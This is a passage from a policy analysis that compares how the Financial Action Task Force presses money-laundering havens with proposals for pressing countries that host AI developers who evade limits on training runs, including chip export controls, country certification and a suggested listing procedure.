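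Meanwhile the American process has moved quickly. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, certified the company's exploration application. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, saying the agency had withheld documents that the law required it to publish (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA had announced no decision by early December. Other companies have also applied, and one, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest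 U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

The Authority still has some influence through its members. The convention forbids them to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules. Allseas, The Metals Company's partner for the mining ship, has its headquarters in Switzerland, and a Japanese smelter has processed The Metals Company's test material. Both countries are parties to the convention and could restrict what those firms do, though they would risk a dispute with Washington.

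An AI agency might have more power over companies under contract to it than the Authority has. A mining company can use the same ship under an American licence as under the Authority's contract, but an AI developer that left the agreement would need another source of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give developers a reason to keep their contracts with the agency. This works only if the main countries that design and make chips take part. If the United States stayed out, a developer could move there and buy from Nvidia, and the agency, like the Authority, would have power only over the subsidiaries that hadn't moved.

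## How does the Financial Action Task Force press countries that tolerate evasion?

An international agency can cancel a company's contract, but it has no similar leverage over a government that lets violators operate. Governments face the same problem with money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from). Launderers look for havens, countries whose weak law or enforcement lets private actors escape the rules, and one haven can undo the work of many strict countries. Governments respond through the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries and publishes two lists of those with deficient controls.

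The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the task force in 1989. It has no treaty. Its members, 38 countries and territories plus two regional organisations, agree on standards, and nine regional bodies spread these to the rest of the world. The network now covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). Their governments have made a political promise to follow the standards, which bind a bank only once national law requires it to follow them.

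### The United Arab Emirates, 2019 to 2024

In the 40 recommendations that make up its standards, the Financial Action Task Force asks countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, find out who really owns companies, and help foreign investigators.

Officials from other countries check a country's compliance in a mutual evaluation. They grade its law against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They also grade its results on eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can therefore score well for a law that requires banks to report suspicious payments but badly on results because the banks report almost nothing.

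The United Arab Emirates (UAE) passed an anti-money-laundering law in 2018, shortly before its evaluation. But the assessors found that the UAE prosecuted few launderers, especially in Dubai, whose trade in gold, property and cash attracts them. The country also had 39 separate company registers, which made it hard to find out who owned each company.

| Stage | What happens | Date for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
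| Evaluation | Assessors visit, then grade laws and results | Visit in July 2019, report in April 2020 |
| Observation | The country has about a year to fix the worst gaps | 2020 to early 2022, longer than usual because of the pandemic |
| Grey list | The country agrees to an action plan with deadlines | 4 March 2022 |
| Review | The task force finds the plan substantially complete | October 2023 |
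| Site visit | Assessors check that the reforms are real and likely to last | Early 2024 |
| Removal | Members vote the country off the list | 23 February 2024 |

The UAE made many of its legal changes during the observation period. In 2020 it required companies to report their real owners, and in 2021 it set up an office to coordinate the work and a special money-laundering court in Dubai. The task force still listed the UAE because the remaining problems were mostly about results. The seven-point action plan required the UAE, among other things, to show a sustained rise in money-laundering prosecutions and in requests to other countries for evidence, to get more and better reports from banks and dealers, and to act against sanctions evasion.

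The UAE government reported fines of 249 million dirhams (about $68 million) for most of 2023, up from 76 million in all of 2022. KnowYourCountry's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024) reproduces the grey list after the February meeting, which names 21 countries and does not include the UAE.

Some doubted that the UAE had earned its removal from the FATF's list. In 2023 a Dubai court had refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers, businessmen wanted in South Africa over one of its largest corruption scandals. The European Parliament voted in April 2024 against taking the UAE off the EU's own list of high-risk countries, and the EU did not remove it until 2025.

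Monaco took a little longer to leave the grey list. The task force listed it in June 2024 and gave its reforms preliminary approval two years later, but Monaco still had to pass a site visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). It came off the list on 30 October 2026.

### The two lists in late 2026

The task force updates both lists three times a year, in February, June and October. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places on the grey list in June. In October the task force removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which leaves 18.

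| List | Who is on it | What the task force asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | North Korea, Iran | Extra checks on customers and payments, plus restrictions on banking links |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Extra checks |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | To take its findings into account when judging risk |

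The Financial Action Task Force's harshest countermeasures are against North Korea. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, countries should close North Korean bank branches on their territory, end their banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks (accounts through which one bank makes payments for another), and limit business with North Koreans generally. Suggested measures against Iran include stopping its banks from opening branches abroad.

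The black list has changed very little in Iran and North Korea. Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016 and has still not carried out most of it. It has joined the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, as the task force wanted, but with reservations that the task force considers far too broad. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions, so foreign banks had few links left to cut.

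Vietnam's response may show whether the threat of a worse listing still persuades a trading country to act. At its October meeting, the task force expressed significant concern about Vietnam's slow progress and said it would consider next steps if nothing improved by its next meeting, in February 2027.

### Why banks react to a list without legal force

The task force doesn't require extra checks on customers from grey-list countries, and it asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. National and EU laws sometimes go further. Until 30 June 2026, British firms had to make extra checks on anyone established in a grey-list or black-list country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that this duty now covers only the black list. The EU keeps its own list, which mostly follows the task force's, and requires extra checks for every country on it.

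Banks react to a listing even where no law requires it. Suppose the task force puts Arvenia on the grey list. A small Arvenian bank has no branch in the United States, so it makes dollar payments through an account with a bank in New York. The New York bank earns $100,000 a year from the account, but after the listing it spends $70,000 a year collecting more documents for each payment. The remaining $30,000 is too little to justify even a small risk of a huge fine. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that let drug money through, and BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking sanctions.

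The New York bank can raise its fees or close the account without an official ordering it to. The Arvenian bank's customers then wait longer for their payments, pay more, and complain to their own government. *FACT Sheets*, by the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, calls banks "unofficial market enforcers" of the task force's findings. It is also hard for Arvenia to negotiate relief, because hundreds of banks each decide for themselves.

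### How much does a listing cost?

The largest published estimate of grey-listing's effect on capital inflows comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They compared capital flows into 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used machine learning to choose which other influences on those flows to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For foreign direct investment alone, the fall was 3 per cent of GDP.

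These effects are enormous, and there are reasons to doubt them. The task force lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may be leaving anyway because of a war or a corrupt government. A statistical method can control for such causes only if somebody has measured them.

Other studies found much less:

- Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of payment messages between banks. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. This is probably closer to what banks actually do, though it counts payments and not their value.
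- Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro studied 126 countries and found no consistent fall in cross-border bank flows after a listing.
- Robert Kudrle looked in 2009 at tax havens that international bodies had blacklisted around 2000. He found no consistent effect on bank investment there either.

The UAE doesn't fit the large estimate. Its economy was worth about $500 billion, so a fall in direct investment equal to 3 per cent of GDP would have been about $15 billion a year. Instead, direct investment rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to about $31 billion in 2023. Oil prices were high and rich Russians were moving money to Dubai, so investment might have risen even faster without the listing. Still, a country that strongly attracts investors can apparently spend two years on the grey list without visible harm.

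Together, the studies suggest that a listing harms most countries, mainly by making payments slower and more expensive, and that nobody knows precisely how much. This uncertainty may not matter much, because governments act on the harm they fear. The UAE, for example, worked hard to get off the list even while large amounts of money were flowing into the country.

### Did listing change national laws?

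The political scientist Julia Morse studied the effect of the task force's lists in a 2019 article in *International Organization* and later in a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. She compared when listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the task force recommends. Listing made countries significantly more likely to pass such a law. The pressure was greater on countries that depended more on foreign banks, as one would expect if banks were doing the enforcing.

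This evidence about legislation is better than the evidence from the studies of capital flows, because researchers can check when a law passed and what it says. But the task force doesn't choose countries at random, so some may have been about to legislate anyway.

Thailand's experience fits Morse's account. The task force put it on the grey list in February 2010 and moved it to the more severe list in February 2012 because it had made too little progress. Thailand passed a new law on terrorist financing a year later and was off both lists by June 2013. Two years on the grey list had not brought enough change, so the prospect of staying on the more severe list probably prompted Thailand to act.

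In 2022 the task force reported a similar change worldwide: 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics think that countries pass these laws for show. In the same 2022 report, the task force found that nearly all of the countries it had assessed were still poor at preventing laundering through banks and other businesses. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested one of the standards, which calls for firms that set up companies to ask their clients for proper identification. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification.

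Since the evaluation round that started in 2013, the task force has graded results as well as laws, so the UAE could not have left the list by passing statutes alone. But officials can produce results for show, for instance by prosecuting many small, easy cases and leaving well-connected launderers alone. The experiment by Findley and colleagues is less discouraging than it first looks, because firms in well-known tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the identification rule much more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

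A more serious criticism is that the system has done little about crime. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' proceeds and costs businesses over a hundred times what it recovers. Defenders reply that seizures don't count crimes deterred because the money would have been hard to hide. That is fair, but nobody has measured those crimes, and one might hope for clearer signs of deterrence after more than thirty years. There is much stronger evidence that listing countries changes their laws than that those laws reduce laundering.

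Pressure from the task force has also hurt charities. In December 2020, after a critical evaluation, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but which also let the interior ministry suspend board members of associations who faced terrorism charges. Turkish civil society groups saw the law as a way to target them. The task force still grey-listed Turkey the next year. It has since rewritten its recommendation on charities, most recently in 2023, to say that controls should be limited to charities at real risk of abuse. A government that wants to harass its critics can still cite the older wording or the need to satisfy the assessors.

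Poor countries have a related complaint. Of the 18 places now on the grey list, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are rich. A poor country has fewer lawyers and investigators to carry out an action plan, and its people depend heavily on money from relatives abroad. The task force tells banks not to disrupt these payments or humanitarian aid, but it doesn't pay for the checks, so a bank may stop serving the country anyway. In 2024 the task force agreed to concentrate on three groups: its own members, high-income countries, and countries with larger financial sectors. It will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list.

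The complaint about powerful members is harder to answer. On 1 December 2026 the task force published its evaluation of the United States. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, notes that it rated the country low on the transparency of company ownership, as it had in 2016, and also low on the supervision of lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Since 2016 the United States had built an ownership register and then given up most of it. A rule of August 2026 permanently exempts domestic companies from reporting their owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, and the present one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The Treasury also plans to delete information about Americans that companies had already filed.

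The task force placed the United States in "enhanced follow-up" rather than on the grey list, so the country must report back and has three years to complete a set of recommended actions. This was defensible, because the US scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and the task force reserves the grey list for countries with much wider failings. Membership does not give immunity, since Iceland, Turkey and South Africa were all members when the task force listed them. But high scores elsewhere do little to help a country if the launderer who stole its money can hide behind an anonymous American company. Listing the United States also seems unlikely to work, because foreign banks need dollars much more than they need business with a country like Arvenia.

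Politics also affects who gets listed. In February 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey initially resisted putting Pakistan on the grey list. China and Saudi Arabia gave way, and Turkey could not block the listing alone. India's foreign minister later took credit for keeping Pakistan on the list. Russia has stayed off both lists, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked for its blacklisting and the members suspended it from the task force on 24 February 2023 (FATF, 2026).

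### The conditions behind the method

No study separates the reasons why listing led so many countries to change their laws, but the cases suggest six. Each comes with a question that anyone proposing a similar list, including one for AI, could try to answer.

1. Listed countries need something that private firms elsewhere supply, and they can't easily replace it. What share of the supply do firms in the participating countries control, and how long would a substitute take?
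2. Those firms lose money or risk a penalty if they ignore the list. Has any authority fined a supplier heavily enough for the others to notice?
3. The standards are specific, and outsiders can check results as well as statutes. Could two teams of assessors visit the same country and reach roughly the same grades?
4. A country can't veto its own listing, and one friend can't veto it either. How many members does it take to block a decision, and would a major power's allies be enough?
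5. A listed country knows what it must do to get off, and others have done it. Does each listing come with a written plan, and how many countries have completed theirs?
6. The harm builds up slowly enough to wait for reform. The UAE's case took more than four and a half years from the first site visit to removal, and Monaco spent 28 months on the list alone. How much damage could a violator do in that time, and could anyone reverse it?

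## How could countries that shelter AI violators be pressed to change?

The Financial Action Task Force has leverage because countries need foreign banks. Countries that host data centres need foreign chips, so governments could try a similar method on AI havens, which are countries whose weak laws or enforcement let developers escape an agreement's limits. No agreement is in force, so no country is a haven in this strict sense yet, but the conditions that would produce one already exist.

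### What makes a country a haven

Suppose Corvia, where Quillon rented its chips, becomes known for asking data centre customers no questions. To attract more developers like Quillon, Corvia needs chips and the electricity to run them, about 14 megawatts for 10,000 H100s and their cooling. Corvia's law must also be weak, with either no statute on training runs or one that nobody enforces. Finally, its government must gain from ignoring violations.

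Malaysia shows how large that gain could be. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its state of Johor has more than 8,500 megawatts of data centre capacity in the pipeline, according to Gibson's *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (2026). That is about 600 times what those 10,000 chips need. Any government in Malaysia's position would hesitate to drive tenants away, though this doesn't make Malaysia a haven.

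A country can also shelter a company without hosting its chips. If Quillon moved its head office to a country with no law on training runs and rented its chips elsewhere, cutting off that country's chip supply would achieve nothing. Cloud providers in other countries would have to refuse to serve companies based in the sheltering country.

Some governments would fail to act because they lack the means. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. A body with an older mandate may also have no staff who can read a training log, and trade penalties would only leave the country with less money to hire them.

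An unwilling government has the means to enforce the agreement, or could easily get them, but doesn't use them. From outside, it looks the same as a government that lacks the means, because in both cases the training run goes ahead and nobody faces charges. The best way to tell them apart is probably to offer help. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an international body could monitor companies for any government that asked, while the government kept the power to punish them. The paper cites a precedent from aviation. After the UN's aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries trained Kyrgyz officials on site, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

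A government that turns down free inspectors, or accepts them and ignores their reports, is probably unwilling to enforce the agreement. But it might turn them down only because it fears spies, so it should have some choice over which countries the inspectors come from.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The monitoring service is an optional part of the main proposal for dealing with havens. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to it.

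To earn a certificate, a country might have to license models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not serve an unlicensed developer. The organisation would check results as well as statutes, as the task force does. This standard is much less strict than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban most such models.

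National regulators would inspect the developers, and the organisation would assess the regulators. This would keep the leading companies' secrets away from international staff, who might pass them to a rival country. But the organisation would have to trust, for example, what the American regulator told it about American companies.

Whether an import ban would make Corvia better off complying depends on how much of its AI-related exports the organisation's members buy. As a rough illustration, suppose Corvia earns $300 million a year from unlicensed developers. To earn a certificate, it would have to give up that income and spend $20 million a year supervising its data centres, at a total cost of $320 million a year. Suppose also that its AI-related exports bring in $1 billion a year in profit, and that it can't sell the banned goods to anyone else. The ban would cost Corvia $100 million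 a year if members buy 10 per cent of those exports, which is too little to make complying worthwhile, and $500 million if they buy half, which is enough. Complying becomes the better choice once members buy more than 32 per cent.

The ban on chip exports would add to the pressure over time, since Corvia's data centres would lose customers as their chips aged. Each new member would also make it costlier for other countries to stay out. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could start the process. The calculation suggests those players would need to include some very large markets.

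Members would have reasons not to enforce the bans. If Arvenia makes servers, it would like to keep selling them to Corvia and let other members lose the sales. Trager and colleagues propose making both bans a condition of certification. Arvenia would have to write them into its law, and if it repealed them it would lose its certificate and its access to members' markets. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left the arrangement, others might follow.

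Aviation and shipping already work somewhat like this. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its safety oversight falls short of international standards, and ports can detain ships from countries that break maritime rules. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade provisions were more likely to have their intended effects. That supports this approach, though governments may accept trade provisions mainly in treaties they already intend to enforce.

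AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car with a model trained in Corvia. If a developer keeps its forbidden model in-house, other countries have no export to block. The proposal also doesn't cover AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so Corvia could protect a favoured developer by taking over its project and calling it military.

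### Trade limits on countries outside an agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies more on chip controls than on import restrictions. Its parties would deny chip sales to non-parties by default, so a seller would need a strong reason to get permission. Parties would also control exports of chipmaking equipment and offer countries that join both security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and then disrupt the work by means the draft does not specify.

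Trade limits on non-parties have worked before, at least as part of a package of measures. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also stopped importing some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol.

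The Montreal Protocol's trade limits were probably one reason why South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, but it is difficult to say how much they contributed overall. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to help pay poorer countries' costs. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell by then, whereas AI developers have no comparable substitute for a large training run.

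Under the Protocol, a non-party could keep trading if the parties found that it was meeting the treaty's limits anyway. An AI agreement could treat Taiwan the same way, since its disputed status may keep it from joining. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, modelled on Taiwan's acceptance of nuclear inspections.

The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on every product that AI from Corvia had helped to make would probably not be feasible either. Members could more easily refuse to buy Corvian cloud services and models, because buyers know who the seller is and what the contract covers.

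Trager and colleagues think that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would allow such limits. Governments may restrict trade to protect life or their essential security if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel might ask how much a ban helps, how much trade it blocks and whether a milder measure would work. In 2022, panels rejected the American claim that steel tariffs were a security measure. The United States appealed to a WTO body that no longer had any members, which left the rulings without effect. A country that was unfairly cut off from chips might therefore win its case without gaining anything.

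### The American rule on five countries

The closest real example is the unilateral American rule of November 2026. It restricts remote access and requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. American-owned buyers are exempt. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

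BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips or lower their status in the American export control system. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary doesn't limit the import restrictions to AI products, so a country might also lose sales of unrelated goods, such as furniture.

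It is unclear what a government must do to avoid these penalties. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that companies need clearer guidance.

The Malaysian government's first response was to cooperate. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply and his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, but Johari said the government had received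 no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and, as quoted by AsiaOne, "We cannot simply accuse."

On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as a requirement that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. The November rule instead concerns advanced chips entering Malaysia or changing hands there, so he may have been referring to a separate demand in trade talks.

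Singapore replied that it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their links with it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that two ministries were studying the details. Gibson adds that Singapore had begun talks on "trusted access" for its companies and that Brazil was monitoring developments.

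Malaysia and Singapore had both acted against diversion before the rule. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. This came ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, which suggests that the threat of restrictions can change a country's rules quickly. But the permit requirement doesn't cover customers who rent chips inside Malaysia. Earlier that year, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models in a local data centre.

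Singapore used its fraud law in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. The law minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and might contain Nvidia chips. These cases, like Taiwan's, depended on someone having lied to a supplier. Another minister told parliament that Singapore enforces multilateral export controls but has no duty to enforce a single country's. That reasoning would not exempt Singapore from enforcing an AI agreement it had joined.

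| Measure | Status | Who faces it | What they lose | How they can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification by Trager and colleagues | Proposal | Uncertified countries | AI-related sales to members, and possibly chips | Meet the standard |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Non-parties | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Join |
| Montreal Protocol | Treaty in force | Non-parties | Trade in listed chemicals and some products | Join, or show compliance |
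| US rule of November 2026 | Unilateral control in force | Five named countries | Licence-free access to advanced chips for most buyers | The rule's summary gives no route |

The route in the last row is empty because the United States named Malaysia even though it had introduced its permit rule sixteen months earlier, and didn't explain what more it should have done. A government that expects the same treatment whether or not it reforms has little reason to reform.

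### Would the task force's method work on AI?

Chips are a better source of pressure than banking in one respect, because a few firms make almost all advanced chips and the machines that produce them, whereas hundreds of banks each decide how to treat a listed country. Those firms also react quickly, as Nvidia did after the November rule. Governments could increase the pressure with a "no undercut" policy, which Trager and colleagues borrow from existing export control groups. Under this policy, if the Netherlands refused a sale to Corvia, no other member would approve it.

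Chinese chips could weaken this pressure. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. China probably has few chips to spare while its own developers are short of them. If it had more to spare and stayed outside the agreement, a listed country would have another supplier. If China joined, havens would lose access to both main sources of chips.

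Listing also takes longer to have an effect through chips than through payments, because a data centre can keep using the chips it has. The threat would therefore put the most pressure on a country that wants its data centres to keep growing.

The biggest obstacle is that governments have not agreed on a standard for AI like the task force's. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample did not even define general-purpose AI. Assessors could start with what is easier to measure, such as whether a country knows where its large clusters are.

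Even with a good standard, rivalry between the United States and China would make it harder to press countries that shelter violators. Trager and colleagues note that the major powers had similar interests in aviation safety and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but have different interests in AI. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either country could use its veto to protect a friendly country that shelters violators.

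The other serious difference is time. The task force can wait years for a country to reform, but a listing can't stop a training run that has started. This is a strong reason to prefer certification, which would require a country to show, before it received the chips, that it could supervise its data centres.

### A possible listing procedure

Countries that already have chips, or that let their supervision lapse after certification, would still need a list. Its criteria should be things that two teams of assessors would judge alike. A country might have to meet five:

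1. Its law forbids runs above the limit and applies to companies as well as people.
2. Its register includes at least 95 per cent of the large clusters that assessors find by other means.
3. Its authority can halt a run within 24 hours, and has done so in an unannounced drill.
4. It preserves logs within a day when another party asks.
5. It has investigated every credible report of a violation, including those about its most important companies.

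If assessors found that Corvia failed some of these, the deadlines could run as follows.

| Latest date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Corvia receives the findings and the evidence. Sellers may replace its broken chips but not add to its total. |
| Day 14 | Corvia replies, and the agreement's technical body offers inspectors and lawyers. |
| Day 30 | Corvia accepts a written plan and lets inspectors into its large data centres. New deliveries resume to the sites they monitor. |
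| Day 90 | Corvia issues emergency rules that allow its authority to halt a run. |
| Day 365 | Its parliament passes the full statute. |

A government that was willing to cooperate but had no inspectors would lose about a month of new deliveries. One that refused the plan would go on the list at day 30, and one that missed a later deadline without good reason would go on the list at that point. Members would stop selling chips to listed countries and stop buying their cloud services and models. If nothing changed after six months, members could add visa bans for the officials responsible. The procedure should not restrict unrelated goods, because that would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with AI.

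The hold on new chips has to start at once, or Corvia would stockpile during the talks. That is harsh on a country that turns out to have done nothing wrong, so an independent panel should be able to lift the hold within days if the evidence is weak.

Listing should take effect unless two-thirds of the other members vote against it. Removal should work the same way. Once Corvia passed a new assessment, it would come off the list within 60 days unless two-thirds voted to keep it on, so a single rival could not block its removal. The United States and China may refuse to give up their vetoes, and the procedure would then work only against countries that neither of them protects.

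### Would chip powers just discipline weaker states?

The November rule is good evidence for critics of such a list, because the United States chose the five countries on its own and exempted its own companies. Anwar defended accepting conditions on American firms by saying that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. A government in that position might sign an AI agreement but still feel that others had imposed it, and then enforce it as little as it could.

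One reply is that powerful countries already press others to change without a treaty, and that published criteria for listing countries, a right of reply and a way off the list would restrain them. This would be a fair bargain for Malaysia only if the criteria applied to every country.

Assessors should start with the United States and China, which have the most chips and the largest developers. Trager and colleagues would also give countries without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board, but reserve some influence for the most advanced states so that they take part.

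Even if the same criteria applied to every country, powerful countries would face less pressure. Malaysia can't cut off the United States, and a developer could take shelter in a powerful country outside the agreement, much as The Metals Company turned to the US government for a mining licence. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chipmaking machines, chips and memory that American companies could not quickly replace, but they would be very reluctant to do so because all three depend on American military support.

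Weaker countries could reasonably ask for something in return for accepting the list. Ho and colleagues regard how to attract participants as an unsolved question, but speculate that shared access to advanced AI might help. An agreement could promise certified countries a minimum supply of chips, or computing time in other members' data centres, which no single government could withdraw. Malaysia would then have a reason to supervise its tenants even when nobody was threatening it.
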